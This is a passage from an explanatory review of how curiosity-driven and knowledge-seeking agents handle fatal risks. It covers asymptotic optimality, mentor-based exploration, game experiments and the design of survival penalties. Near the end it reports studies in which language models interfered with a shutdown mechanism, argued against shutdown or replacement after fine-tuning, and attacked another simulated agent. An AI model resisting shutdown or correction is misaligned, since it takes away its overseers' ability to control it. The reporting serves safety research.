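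This often makes no difference for an ordinary reward-driven agent, because if the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst future is an endless run of zeros, which has the same value as death. The two interpretations give different values when the lowest reward isn't 0, as in the perilous environment, where it was 1.

The two interpretations of missing probability also give different results when rewards are negative. If rewards range from −1 to 0 and the discount factor is 0.9, an agent that interprets missing probability as death values it at 0, the best possible outcome. A pessimistic agent expects −1 at every step and values it at −10, the worst. Since the pessimistic agent assumes that every history continues, adding a constant to all its rewards no longer changes its behaviour. With the square utility function, if the worst future is one in which the agent predicts every observation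 with certainty, that future is also worth −10, and the pessimistic agent would rather watch the coin, which is worth −5.

For an agent that values information gain, the worst future is typically one in which it learns nothing more, and that is worth the same as death. Suppose it expects to learn 3 bits in its first year inside the black hole. After that, programs with 95% of the weight stop producing output, and the rest predict 1 bit a year forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the pessimistic agent values entering at 3 + 0.05 × 9 = 3.45 bits. It values staying outside at 10 bits, so it stays out. An agent that normalised its predictions would ignore the programs that stopped and value entering at 3 + 9 = 12 bits, so it would go in.

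Pessimism protects the agent in this case, but it would also keep the agent out of a harmless cave if its models made no predictions about the inside. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that interpreting missing probability as ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. They suggest there might be a better-founded way to normalise predictions.

If designers interpret missing probability as death, they have to assign a utility to histories that end, and they can make it as low as they like, even lower than the utility of any history that continues. Pessimism doesn't allow this, because a pessimistic agent never treats missing probability as worse than the worst continuation. If the worst that can happen to a knowledge-seeking agent is that it learns nothing more, pessimism alone won't stop it from giving up its future for a large enough discovery.

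## Does exploring everything destroy the explorer?

An agent that underestimates its risk of death may run a fatal experiment by mistake. A reward-driven agent can also die because its designers wanted a guarantee that it would eventually act well in any world. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that exploring enough to meet this guarantee will, in a sufficiently difficult world, leave the agent destroyed or incapacitated.

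Much of the theory of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other. No mistake is then permanent, so the agent can safely try everything. The assumption is false in an environment with a black hole, because an agent that enters one can't get back out.

### What the guarantee requires

Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter defined two versions of the guarantee in 2011. Both use the expected discounted reward from the current step onward, rescaled so that a reward of 1 at every step forever has a value of 1.

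- **Strong asymptotic optimality:** in every computable environment, with probability 1, the gap between the value of the agent's policy and the value of the best policy shrinks to zero.
- **Weak asymptotic optimality:** the average of that gap over all the steps so far shrinks to zero.

Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers at each step. The better lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3, and the worse one does so with probability 1/3. An agent that pulls the worse lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on pulls it 20 times in the first million steps. Its average shortfall in expected reward tends to zero compared with always pulling the better lever, so it behaves as weak asymptotic optimality requires. It fails the strong version because each pull of the worse lever lowers its expected reward at that step by 1/3, however late the pull comes.

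Both versions compare the agent with the best policy from its current position. Cohen and colleagues pointed out in a paper the previous year that an agent which kills itself on the first step, and receives 0 from then on, counts as asymptotically optimal because no policy could do better from there. Designers often want the agent's rewards to stay close to what it could have earned from the beginning, a stricter test that an agent trapped on its first step fails.

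### Trying everything

The proof needs one assumption about the true environment, which Cohen and colleagues call "No Heaven". Under this assumption, the agent can't receive near-maximal rewards forever, so its value can't approach 1. The agent may still receive a reward of 1 infinitely often, as long as such rewards don't fill most of the period it cares about.

Suppose an agent in a laboratory earns an average reward of 0.6 and keeps passing a red lever. It has pulled the lever three times, and nothing happened. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one until the fourth pull, after which every reward is 1 forever. If the agent never pulls the lever again, it will observe the same things in both worlds. But in the second world, it is one action away from a value of 1 each time it passes the lever, while its own policy is worth 0.6. The gap of 0.4 never closes, so the agent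 isn't asymptotically optimal in the second world.

The guarantee covers every computable environment, including a world in which the fourth pull of the lever leads to heaven, since a program for the real world needs only a small addition to become a program for that one. The agent therefore has to pull the lever a fourth time. The same argument then applies to a world in which the fifth pull leads to heaven, then the sixth, and so on without end.

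This is the "Try Everything" lemma. Its general form covers any rule for choosing actions that a program can carry out, followed for any finite number of steps from any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. With probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent does so infinitely many times. Cohen and colleagues prove the lemma for longer sequences by induction. If the agent completes the first four steps of a five-step sequence infinitely often, it is infinitely often one action away from a possible heaven, so it must also take the fifth step infinitely often.

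### Destroyed or incapacitated

Suppose some sequence of actions has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it, and the opportunity keeps coming back. The agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts, and at most about a one in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000. By the lemma, the number of attempts has no limit, so the probability of surviving them all is zero.

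The theorem applies to any event, including the agent's destruction. With probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, for any fixed number of steps and any fixed probability above zero, the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to bring it about within that many steps with at least that probability. For example, a spacecraft that runs out of fuel far from any black hole can no longer steer into one.

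Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if its own destruction has become inaccessible. The word fits an advanced agent acting in the real world because such an agent has many ways to destroy itself, and most of them are also ways to do other things. If it lost them all, it would lose a great deal of ability. Nobody would call a chess program incapacitated just because it can't destroy itself.

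The proof applies to whatever event someone counts as the agent's destruction, even if they think an agent survives in its copies.

The result is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, because they need to respond only to opportunities that arise on a fraction of steps that does not shrink to zero. Such an agent must keep pulling the red lever if it appears at every hundredth step, but can ignore it if it appears only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

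The theorem doesn't specify when the agent will be destroyed, which could be extremely far in the future. It also doesn't show that a rational agent has to take these risks. An agent that maximises expected utility weights the possible heaven behind the red lever by its probability. Suppose each pull has a 1% chance of destroying the agent and a probability q of leading to heaven, and otherwise changes nothing. Ignoring any loss from the act of pulling, the agent's expected gain is 0.4q and its expected loss is 0.006, so it pulls only if q is above 1.5%. An asymptotically optimal agent has to keep pulling even if it thinks q is one in a billion.

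One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing out on flight for the rest of his life, but he thought it was unlikely and never tested it. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to test the idea, however unlikely it seemed.

A pure knowledge-seeking agent may also run a fatal experiment once it has little safe research left, but only because the experiment has the higher expected utility, whereas the asymptotically optimal agent has to take fatal risks even when they have the lower expected utility.

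### When an agent stops exploring

Orseau proved that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues illustrate how such an agent can sensibly stop exploring, using a simplified version with two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 never giving a reward, 1/4 to the rewards starting at step 0, 1/12 to their starting at step 1, and so on.

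If the agent never tries action 1, its policy is worth 0.5. If it tries action 1 at step 0, it has a 1/4 chance of finding that the action already gives reward, an outcome worth 1. Otherwise, it loses one step's reward and goes back to action 0, an outcome worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Trying action 1 is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, which is more than 0.5, so the best policy must include some exploration.

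Suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting date up to step 100, and the probability that action 1 will never yield anything rises to 102/103. Another trial is worth at most 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1 = 0.455, which is less than 0.5, so the agent stops exploring for good. By the same calculation, it would stop after a failure as early as step 9.

Action 1 still has a one-in-103 chance of starting to give reward, and the agent will never find out whether it does. The agent has still done the best it could by its own estimates. Cohen and colleagues think AIXI's willingness to stop exploring seems reasonable, given what happens to agents that never stop.

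In their example, the agent loses only one step's reward when a trial fails. If a failed trial were fatal, trying action 1 at step 0 would be worth 0.25 instead of 0.5875, and the agent would choose the safe action, which is worth 0.5. Waiting wouldn't help, because the chance that action 1 has started yielding reward never reaches one half.

### When an agent stops too soon

An agent can also explore too little. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a badly chosen prior can keep AIXI from exploring at all.

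A prior can make AIXI follow any program for choosing actions, such as one that keeps it in the room where it started, as long as it expects enough reward from doing so. The prior puts about 99% of its weight on the hypothesis that the world behaves normally while AIXI follows the program and gives 0 reward forever once it does anything else. AIXI never finds evidence against this hypothesis by staying in the room, because the hypothesis predicts the same observations there as AIXI's usual mixture of hypotheses. AIXI expects a reward of at most about 0.0099 from leaving, so it stays if it expects more than 0.01 from staying.

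Leike and Hutter call this a "dogmatic" prior. In one of their examples, AIXI earns rewards for predicting a sequence of bits, but its prior makes it follow a program that gets only a third of them right. It would do better by guessing at random, but it never tries because it expects the consequences to be worse. The survival agent that never again takes an action it suspects will delete its program has a similar problem, although its avoidance comes from its utility function.

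Such priors are artificial, and Leike and Hutter say we should regard them as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural prior that would rule them out. The result also shows that an agent can be safe without having good judgment, since it may stay out of a black hole only because its prior is biased against leaving its room.

A knowledge-seeking agent with the same prior would have some reason to leave. If its first observation outside would settle whether the threat is real, leaving would give it at least 0.08 bits of information, the entropy of a question with a 99% likely answer. So it would leave once its remaining safe research was worth less than that, even though it was almost certain it would never learn anything again.

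### Exploring for information

Giving a reward-driven agent a separate reason to explore can correct for a bad prior. In two such agents, that reason comes from the knowledge-seeking agent of Orseau and colleagues.

BayesExp normally maximises expected reward, but when the information it could gain exceeds a threshold, it explores for a while in the way it expects to be most informative. The threshold falls over time, so the agent eventually investigates even small uncertainties. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal, but Leike and Hutter object that it has to take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

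Cohen and colleagues introduced the agent Inq, short for "Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner", in 2019. Inq considers "expeditions" of every length, each the most informative plan for that number of steps. Its probability of taking the next step of an expedition is proportional to the information it expects from the whole expedition, up to a limit of 1/2 for a one-step expedition and 1/12 for each step of a two-step one. Inq makes a new random choice at every step, so it completes a given two-step expedition with a probability of at most 1/144. It never commits to a whole expedition, because repeatedly getting stuck in long ones would make its expected reward keep collapsing.

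Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal if its planning horizon doesn't keep growing. Lattimore and Hutter proved that agents that never choose at random can't be strongly asymptotically optimal. Leike and Hutter cited that proof when they listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, but it doesn't cover agents that sometimes choose at random, which can explore less and less often without ever stopping.

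Finite information may not save these agents. It makes Inq's probability of exploring fall to zero, but the probability can fall so slowly that the agent still explores infinitely often. For one-step expeditions, the proof bounds the expected sum of the squares of Inq's exploration probabilities. A probability of 1/t at step t would satisfy this bound, since the squares add up to about 1.64. But the probabilities themselves add up to 7.5 after 1,000 steps and 14.4 after a million, and their sum grows without limit.

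Even an agent with a finite amount left to learn can run enough dangerous experiments to make its destruction very likely. Suppose it has 100 bits left to learn, and each dangerous experiment yields 0.01 bits and has a 0.1% chance of killing it. The agent could run 10,000 such experiments before it ran out of things to learn, and it would have about one chance in 22,000 of surviving them all.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that both agents will end up destroyed or incapacitated. They conclude the same about a third agent, which uses Thompson sampling. It picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to the hypothesis's probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. All three agents satisfy the Try Everything lemma, even in a world that offers a heaven.

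### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose a different agent, Mentee, that never explores on its own initiative. When it wants to learn something, it lets a mentor choose its actions. The mentor could be a person or an existing program that its designers trust. Mentee starts with a finite-entropy prior over environments and another over the mentor's possible policies. It updates its beliefs about the world after every observation, but it updates its beliefs about the mentor only when the mentor acts. The probability that Mentee defers to the mentor at a given step is:

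Σₘ Σₖ 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min{1, (η/m) × IG(m, k)}

Here m is the length of a possible period of mentoring, k is how many steps ago that period would have begun (from 0 to m − 1), and IG(m, k) is the information Mentee would have expected from it at the time. The constant η sets how readily Mentee asks for help. The weights 1/(m²(m + 1)) add up to 1, so the total never exceeds 1, and it falls to zero if there is nothing left to learn from the mentor.

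Inq uses nearly the same formula, but it calculates the information it would gain from the most informative plan it can find, while Mentee calculates what it would learn by watching the mentor. If no sensible mentor would enter a black hole, the information Mentee could gain inside one has little effect on how often it defers to the mentor.

Cohen and colleagues prove two results for Mentee, provided that its planning horizon doesn't keep growing and its prior includes the mentor's true policy:

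- Its probability of deferring falls to zero.
- Its value eventually at least matches the mentor's, and may exceed it.

Either result would be easy to get alone. An agent that always deferred would match the mentor, but it would never do better and would take up all the mentor's time. Mentee achieves both because, once it has nothing more to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict what would happen if the mentor took over. If it predicts more reward from that than from its own plan, it switches.

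They tested Mentee in a simulated ten-by-ten grid containing walls, traps and dispensers that had a 75% chance of giving a reward of 1. The dispensers were at least five moves from the start. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than Inq, BayesExp, the Thompson sampling agent and its own mentor, to which it deferred on about 6.7% of steps. The other three agents explored until they fell into traps, even though every agent began by treating each cell as equally likely to be empty or to contain a wall, a dispenser or a trap. Exploration had been useful in the 2019 tests, which used grids without traps. In those tests, Inq did about as well as BayesExp and, on larger grids, better than Thompson sampling.

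The comparison isn't entirely fair to the rivals, because only Mentee had help from someone who knew where the traps were. It shows how valuable a good mentor can be, but not how Mentee would do with a poor one. Traps worth −30 also fall outside the theory, which assumes rewards between 0 and 1.

### If the mentor makes mistakes

The mentor has to be safe, but it doesn't have to be good at earning rewards, as the random walker in the grid shows. Cohen and colleagues accept that leaving exploration to a mentor would be pointless if the mentor might cause the disaster the designers fear. Suppose Mentee keeps deferring on 6.7% of steps, as it did in the test, and each of the mentor's actions has a 1% chance of being fatal. After 1,000 steps, Mentee would have deferred about 67 times and would have a roughly even chance of being dead.

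Even a perfect mentor makes only Mentee's exploration safe. When Mentee acts on its own, it does whatever it thinks will earn the most reward, and it may generalise badly from what it has seen. If it wrongly believes that a black hole contains a large reward, it can fly in without consulting the mentor.

Cohen and colleagues think it is better to let the mentor block dangerous actions and leave the rest to the agent, provided the mentor can recognise those actions as the agent is about to take them. But a mentor may have avoided a complicated and dangerous plan only because the plan never occurred to it, and might not recognise the danger if the agent tried it. Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a stricter rule, under which the agent takes an action in a given state only if it has seen the mentor take it there. This works only when the world has a finite number of states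 that the agent can recognise.

Mentee's guarantee has the same loophole as asymptotic optimality, because it compares Mentee with the mentor from Mentee's current position. If Mentee is already inside a black hole, the mentor could do no better from there, so the guarantee still holds.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) closes this loophole by comparing the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an early disaster counts against the agent for the rest of its life. The paper begins with a choice between two unfamiliar actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. Without further assumptions, no learner can be sure of choosing correctly.

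Their agent avoids this by asking a mentor and applying the answer to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that an action that is safe in one state is probably safe in similar states, just as a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer. The agent follows its own plan only if the mentor has already approved the same action in a sufficiently similar state, and otherwise asks. They prove that as the time horizon grows, the average gap between the agent's rewards and the mentor's shrinks to zero, and so does the fraction of steps on which the agent asks for help.

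The fraction of steps on which the agent asks its mentor for help may shrink very slowly. If it takes n numbers to describe a state, the limit on requests over T steps grows like T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constant factors, the limit over a million steps is about 32,000 requests if n is 1 and about 530,000 if n is 10. The agent is also only about as safe as its mentor. It would ask before entering a black hole, because the inside resembles nothing it has seen, but a reckless mentor could send it in.

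Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, removes the mentor and lets the agent do nothing instead. Doing nothing always earns 0, while acting can earn up to 1 or lose any amount. His algorithm acts only where it can guarantee that a mistake won't be catastrophic, which in practice means in fairly familiar situations. He proves that if every situation is far from familiar, the agent has no safe way to find out where acting would earn more than 0.

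A pure knowledge-seeking agent is hard to protect in either way without changing what it values. Mentee can leave exploration to its mentor and still collect rewards, but a knowledge-seeking agent would have to leave every experiment to the mentor or risk choosing a fatal one itself. If it could act only in familiar situations, it would stay out of the black hole but miss most of the experiments that could teach it anything.

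## What have curious agents done in experiments when danger was present?

Mentee stayed out of traps because a mentor did its exploring. Most curious agents that researchers have built explore without a mentor, usually in video games, where they can die thousands of times and start again. A restart isn't death in the formal sense, because the agent keeps receiving observations. But researchers can choose whether the agent's rewards stop when a game ends, which changes how much the agent loses by dying.

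### When death is only boring

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, with curiosity as their only reward. At each step, the agent predicted what it would observe next, and its reward was the size of its error. This reward is close to the Shannon utility function, applied to a compressed version of the screen. Although the agents weren't rewarded for game points, the best version outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games.

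Reinforcement-learning programs normally signal to an agent when an episode ends and count no rewards after that point. Burda and colleagues removed this signal because it can produce much of the behavior that would otherwise be credited to curiosity. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, an agent can get a high score when its only reward is 1 point for each step it stays alive. Without the signal, the agent's expected rewards continue through the restart, so death is just another change in what it observes.

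The agents avoided dying anyway. Burda and colleagues explain that death returns the agent to the start of the game, which it has seen many times and can predict well, so it earns little reward there. In Breakout, the remaining bricks form more complicated patterns as the game goes on, and a new game replaces them with the familiar full wall.

This explanation is plausible, but a direct test would have to vary what follows death, for example by restarting some agents in a level they had never seen. Agents of this kind avoid death only because of what they expect to observe afterwards, so if boredom keeps them alive, the ones restarted in a new level should become careless or even die on purpose.

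### When a game over ends the rewards

A second paper, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), compared agents whose rewards stopped at a game over with agents whose rewards continued past it. The agents played Montezuma's Revenge, a game of locked doors and deadly obstacles with 24 rooms on its first level. One neural network with fixed random weights converts each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers. The agent's curiosity reward is the prediction error, which is large for unfamiliar screens.

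Agents trained on this reward alone found more rooms when the reward continued after a game over. One found 21 of the 24 rooms. Burda and colleagues explain the difference with a player called Alice, who is attempting a tricky manoeuvre to reach a room she suspects is there. If she gets a game over, she loses only the time it takes to replay the familiar part of the game. If her rewards stopped at a game over, she might be too cautious to try.

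Suppose Alice earns 1 unit of curiosity reward a minute where she is, with a discount factor of 0.9 per minute, so staying is worth 10. The manoeuvre has a 50% chance of causing a game over. If a game over ends her rewards, she should try the manoeuvre only if the secret room is worth more than 20. If she can instead restart, earn nothing for three minutes and then earn 1 a minute again, a game over is worth 7.3 and the threshold for the room falls to 12.7.

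The experiment therefore supports a basic prediction of the threshold calculation, that agents take fewer risks when they lose more by dying. It can't show how an agent with one life would behave, because even the agents whose rewards stopped at a game over played again, and training used earlier games to improve their later play. Most of the experiments ran for nearly two billion frames.

Burda and colleagues also gave agents the game's score as a reward alongside curiosity. Once these agents had collected all the points they could reliably get, they often kept playing with dangerous objects. They jumped back and forth over a moving skull, slipped between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers suggest that these moments stayed novel because they were hard to reach and the agents had therefore rarely experienced them.

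The agents seem to have been seeking narrow escapes rather than death. The curiosity reward rose when an agent lost a life, but also when it narrowly escaped an enemy, passed a difficult obstacle or picked up an object. The agents also had little to lose by dying, because in most of these experiments a game over stopped the points but not the curiosity reward, and they had already collected the points they knew how to get.

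Later work has tried to improve the curiosity reward. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) makes the reward more consistent by drawing the numbers to be predicted from a normal distribution. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) finds that an agent rewarded for raw prediction error still fails completely when part of its world is random, and proposes rewarding improvements in prediction instead.

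### Accidental rewards for staying alive

A designer can unintentionally give an agent a reason to survive or to die. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found this problem in programs that learn by imitating an expert. A discriminator in the program estimates the probability D that a move came from the expert, and the agent earns more reward when D is higher. Two common reward formulas are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. With either formula, the agent gets 0 once the episode ends, so the first rewards long episodes and the second rewards short ones, as the theorems of Martin and colleagues would lead us to expect.

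To show how strong this effect can be, Kostrikov and colleagues fixed D at 0.5 for every move, so the agent received the same positive reward whatever it did. On Hopper, a simulated walking task in which a fall ends the episode, the agent learned nothing from the expert but still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, because it had learned to keep collecting rewards.

The same formula fails when the task is to finish quickly. In one example, the expert reaches a goal in two moves, which earn 0.30 and 0.48. An agent that goes back after the first move and repeats it collects the 0.30 twice before reaching the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, it earns 1.06 in total, while copying the expert earns 0.77. A simulated robot arm trained with this formula to reach a block as fast as possible failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

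Kostrikov and colleagues solve the problem by having the program learn a reward for the state after the episode ends, as it does for every other state. This end state gets a low reward if the expert avoids ending the episode and a high one if the expert hurries to end it. A knowledge-seeking agent has no expert to copy, so its designers couldn't use this solution.

### Lava and ice

The experiment closest to the black hole used agents that value information gain. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) put agents in a grid containing walls, slippery ice and lava. Falling into the lava ended the episode. Each agent had 10,000 steps in each of five rounds, and the agents differed in what earned them reward.

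The agent rewarded for information gain explored the most but often risked death. It kept returning to the ice to learn exactly how it would slip, and sometimes slid into the lava. An agent rewarded for empowerment, the amount of control it has over what happens next, never died but never left its starting position. An agent rewarded for the sum of the two struck a better balance, making more discoveries per death. It explored most of the grid but avoided areas it couldn't control once it recognised them.

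An ideal Kullback–Leibler agent would eventually learn the odds of slipping and lose interest in the ice, but it might slip many times first. In this experiment a fall only ended the episode, so the agent could carry on exploring afterward. Hayashi and Takahashi argued that curiosity leads agents to seek control, but in this grid curiosity alone led the agent onto the ice, which suggests that curiosity and a desire for control can conflict.

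Mantiuk and colleagues repeated the test with an agent that had to learn its own description of the world from images. The empowerment agent again explored little, though this time it looked around its starting room. Combining the two rewards still helped, but less clearly.

### Agents that live for variety

Another way to make an agent protect itself is to reward it for having many things to do. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022) calls this the maximum occupancy principle. At each step, the agent's reward is the entropy of its choice of action plus, in some versions, the entropy of what happens next. An agent that chooses evenly among nine moves receives 3.2 bits for that choice. A dead agent can only stay dead, so it receives nothing, which gives the agent a reason to avoid dying without a separate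 penalty for death.

In one experiment, a curious agent moved around a grid of four rooms with food in the corners. It lost a unit of energy at every step and died when its energy ran out. It wandered through all four rooms while it had plenty of energy but went almost straight to the food when it was running low. An agent rewarded for eating lived equally long but spent most of its time near one food source.

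In another test, the agent was a mouse that had to get past a cat to reach its food. It often lured the cat around an obstacle, which left the food unguarded. It ran from the cat when it had plenty of energy but risked getting caught when it was close to starving, since starving and being caught would both end the variety it sought.

These agents have a longer-lasting reason to stay alive than a knowledge-seeking agent does, because they can keep varying their behavior after there is nothing left to learn. For example, a mouse that knows every corner of its grid can still move unpredictably.

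But such an agent can't rule out a fatal move altogether. It values randomness in its own choices, so its best policy gives every available move some chance. Suppose it always has nine moves, only one of them fatal. If it values only the entropy of its choices, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' formula gives the fatal move a probability of about one in a billion per step with a discount factor of 0.9, and one in 66 with a factor of 0.5.

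Rewarding unpredictable outcomes as well can make the agent less safe. In one test, the agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart, and its controls were unreliable in half of the arena. When the reward for unpredictable outcomes was larger, the agent spent more time in the unreliable half, and in some settings it died considerably sooner.

In the grid tests, the agents planned with an accurate model of their world, so they didn't have to discover which moves were fatal. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, made the problem harder by hiding whether two food sources contained any food, so an agent had to go and look. The variety-seeking agent moved between the two sources depending on its energy and its beliefs about the food.

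They compared the variety-seeking agent with one based on active inference, a theory in which agents try both to reduce their uncertainty and to reach states they prefer. The active inference agent mostly stayed near one food source. Its designers had given it an explicit preference for not running out of energy, while the variety-seeking agent only needed death to have a value of 0.

### Language models and the poison zone

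Researchers have also put language-model agents, whose goals nobody wrote down as a utility function, in simulated danger. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, told eight models to go north in a simulated grid and collect treasure within 20 steps. The route was safe in one version, but in the other they warned the agent that it had to cross a poison area and would "die soon" if it stepped on the poison.

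| Model | Compliance, safe route | Compliance, poison route | Average steps north, poison route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 33.3% | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 33.3% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 6.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 33.3% | 1.7 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 100% | 100% | 6.7 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 100% | 33.3% | 2.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 100% | 100% | 6.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 100% | 83.3% | 6.2 |

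Across all eight models, average compliance fell from 94% to 65%. Masumori and Ikegami don't state the number of trials, but every rate is a multiple of one-sixth, which would fit six trials per model and condition. If so, GPT-4o complied in all six trials on the safe route and in two of six on the poison route. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, so the results for single models are weak evidence. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

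The models that always complied on the poison route got only 6.7 steps north on average, compared with about 13 or 14 on the safe route, so they probably died before they reached the treasure. If the models expected this, refusing to enter the poison didn't mean putting survival ahead of the task, because even an agent that cared only about treasure would have had no reason to enter. A better test would guarantee that the agent gets the treasure before it dies.

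Masumori and Ikegami didn't vary the wording of the treasure task in this way, but they tested the effect of wording in another experiment. They placed two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials. When they also told the model that it was a player in a simulation game, the rate fell to 16.7%. Gemini-2.5-Flash's rate fell from 50% to zero, while Gemini-2.5-Pro's stayed at 50%.

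Masumori and Ikegami take their results as evidence that the models absorbed "genuine survival instincts" from human writing. The drop for GPT-4o could instead mean that the model was continuing a story about starvation the way people usually write one, and that the extra sentence changed the kind of story. A fixed goal of surviving shouldn't depend so heavily on one sentence, though a model might reasonably care less about dying in what it believes is a game.

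In other experiments, surviving helps the agent complete its task. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Schlatter and colleagues found that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. Like Omohundro's chess robot, a model could do this without having survival as a terminal goal. In the steering paper's own experiment, a small model chooses between "keep" and "stop" in invented shutdown scenarios. The paper cautions that choosing "keep" doesn't demonstrate a goal of self-preservation.

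Researchers can also train a model to argue for its own survival. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on single-turn examples in which the model treated its continued operation as worth preserving. The fine-tuned models then argued against shutdown or replacement in conversations of up to eight turns. One played a university help-desk assistant during an account migration and scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, although it neither refused nor deceived anyone. A model's arguments for staying switched on may reflect the examples it learned from, and they don't show what it would give up to survive.

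## Which utility functions would rule out a fatal experiment?

A designer who wants a knowledge-seeking agent to stay alive could put a price on death, change what the agent values, or add a rule that no discovery can override. One case can test all of these designs. An agent learns 1 bit a year from safe research and has a discount factor of 0.9. It gets a single chance to enter a black hole, where it would learn 30 bits before the hole destroyed it. By the threshold rule, its continuation value is 10 bits, so without a survival term it goes in. (The figures for this agent are invented, and the calculations that use them are original.)

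### Putting a price on death

The simplest survival term subtracts a fixed penalty when the agent dies. Entering the black hole is then worth 30 minus the penalty, and staying out is still worth 10, so any penalty above 20 keeps the agent out. Designers could instead give the agent a bonus for every year it stays alive. With a yearly bonus of b, staying out is worth (1 + b)/(1 − 0.9), which exceeds 30 once b is above 2.

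These are the same design. A bonus of 2 a year forever is worth 20, and an agent that dies loses the bonuses it hasn't yet collected. The bonus therefore works like receiving 20 at the start, which affects no choices, and losing 20 at death.

The penalty needed to deter the agent depends on how long it would otherwise live. Suppose it also has a 5% chance of dying from other causes at the end of each year. Its continuation value falls to 6.9 bits, and refusing the experiment only postpones the penalty. The penalty must now exceed 33.5, or the yearly bonus must exceed 3.35. A penalty of 25 would keep the agent out of the black hole in a safe laboratory, but not in a place with this added risk.

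Even a well-chosen penalty for dying doesn't stop the agent from risking death. With a penalty of 20, dying lowers the agent's utility by 30, because it also loses its continuation value of 10. A 1% chance of death therefore lowers its expected utility by 0.3, and the agent will take that chance for any extra experiment that yields more than 0.3 bits. If it is offered such an experiment worth 0.5 bits every year, it will accept every time and have a 63% chance of dying within a century.

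Designers can make the penalty larger, but the agent then becomes very timid. To make it refuse a 1% risk of death for 30 bits, they need a penalty above 2,990. With that penalty, it would give up 3 bits, three times what it learns in a year, to avoid a one-in-a-thousand risk of dying.

A survival term also changes what the agent does when there is no black hole nearby. Suppose the agent receives the bonus of 2 a year and can retire to a perfectly safe shelter where it learns nothing. The shelter is worth 20. Research that carries a yearly risk r of death is worth 3/(1 − 0.9 × (1 − r)), which is less than 20 when r exceeds 5.6%, so the agent would then choose the shelter. It would never do so without the bonus.

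How well the penalty works also depends on the agent's estimate of the risk. An agent that has survived 20 dangerous experiments may estimate a 1.1% chance of dying in the next one when the real chance is 10%. If the penalty for death is 30 bits, the agent should require 3 bits of information from that experiment, but it requires only 0.33. A larger penalty raises both figures in proportion, so the agent still requires about a ninth of what it should.

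### Capping the value of a discovery

If there is no limit to how much a discovery can be worth, no finite penalty for dying can rule out a fatal experiment. An agent that faces a penalty of a million bits will still die for a discovery worth more than 1,000,010 bits.

Designers could prevent the agent from choosing a fatal experiment by capping the value of what it learns. Suppose no experiment can be worth more than 100, however much it teaches, and the penalty for death is also 100. A fatal experiment is then worth at most 0, so the agent refuses it as long as it has anything left to learn safely. The agent would still accept small risks of death. If it expects to gain another 10 from future learning, a 1% chance of death lowers its expected utility by only 0.01 × (100 + 10) = 1.1.

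A Kullback–Leibler agent with a finite-entropy prior already has a kind of cap, equal to its remaining uncertainty. A penalty of 100 rules out certain death as long as that uncertainty is no more than 100 bits. But a surprising observation can increase the agent's uncertainty, so a penalty that is large enough at the start may later be too small. An artificial cap avoids this problem, and an agent whose prior has infinite entropy needs one.

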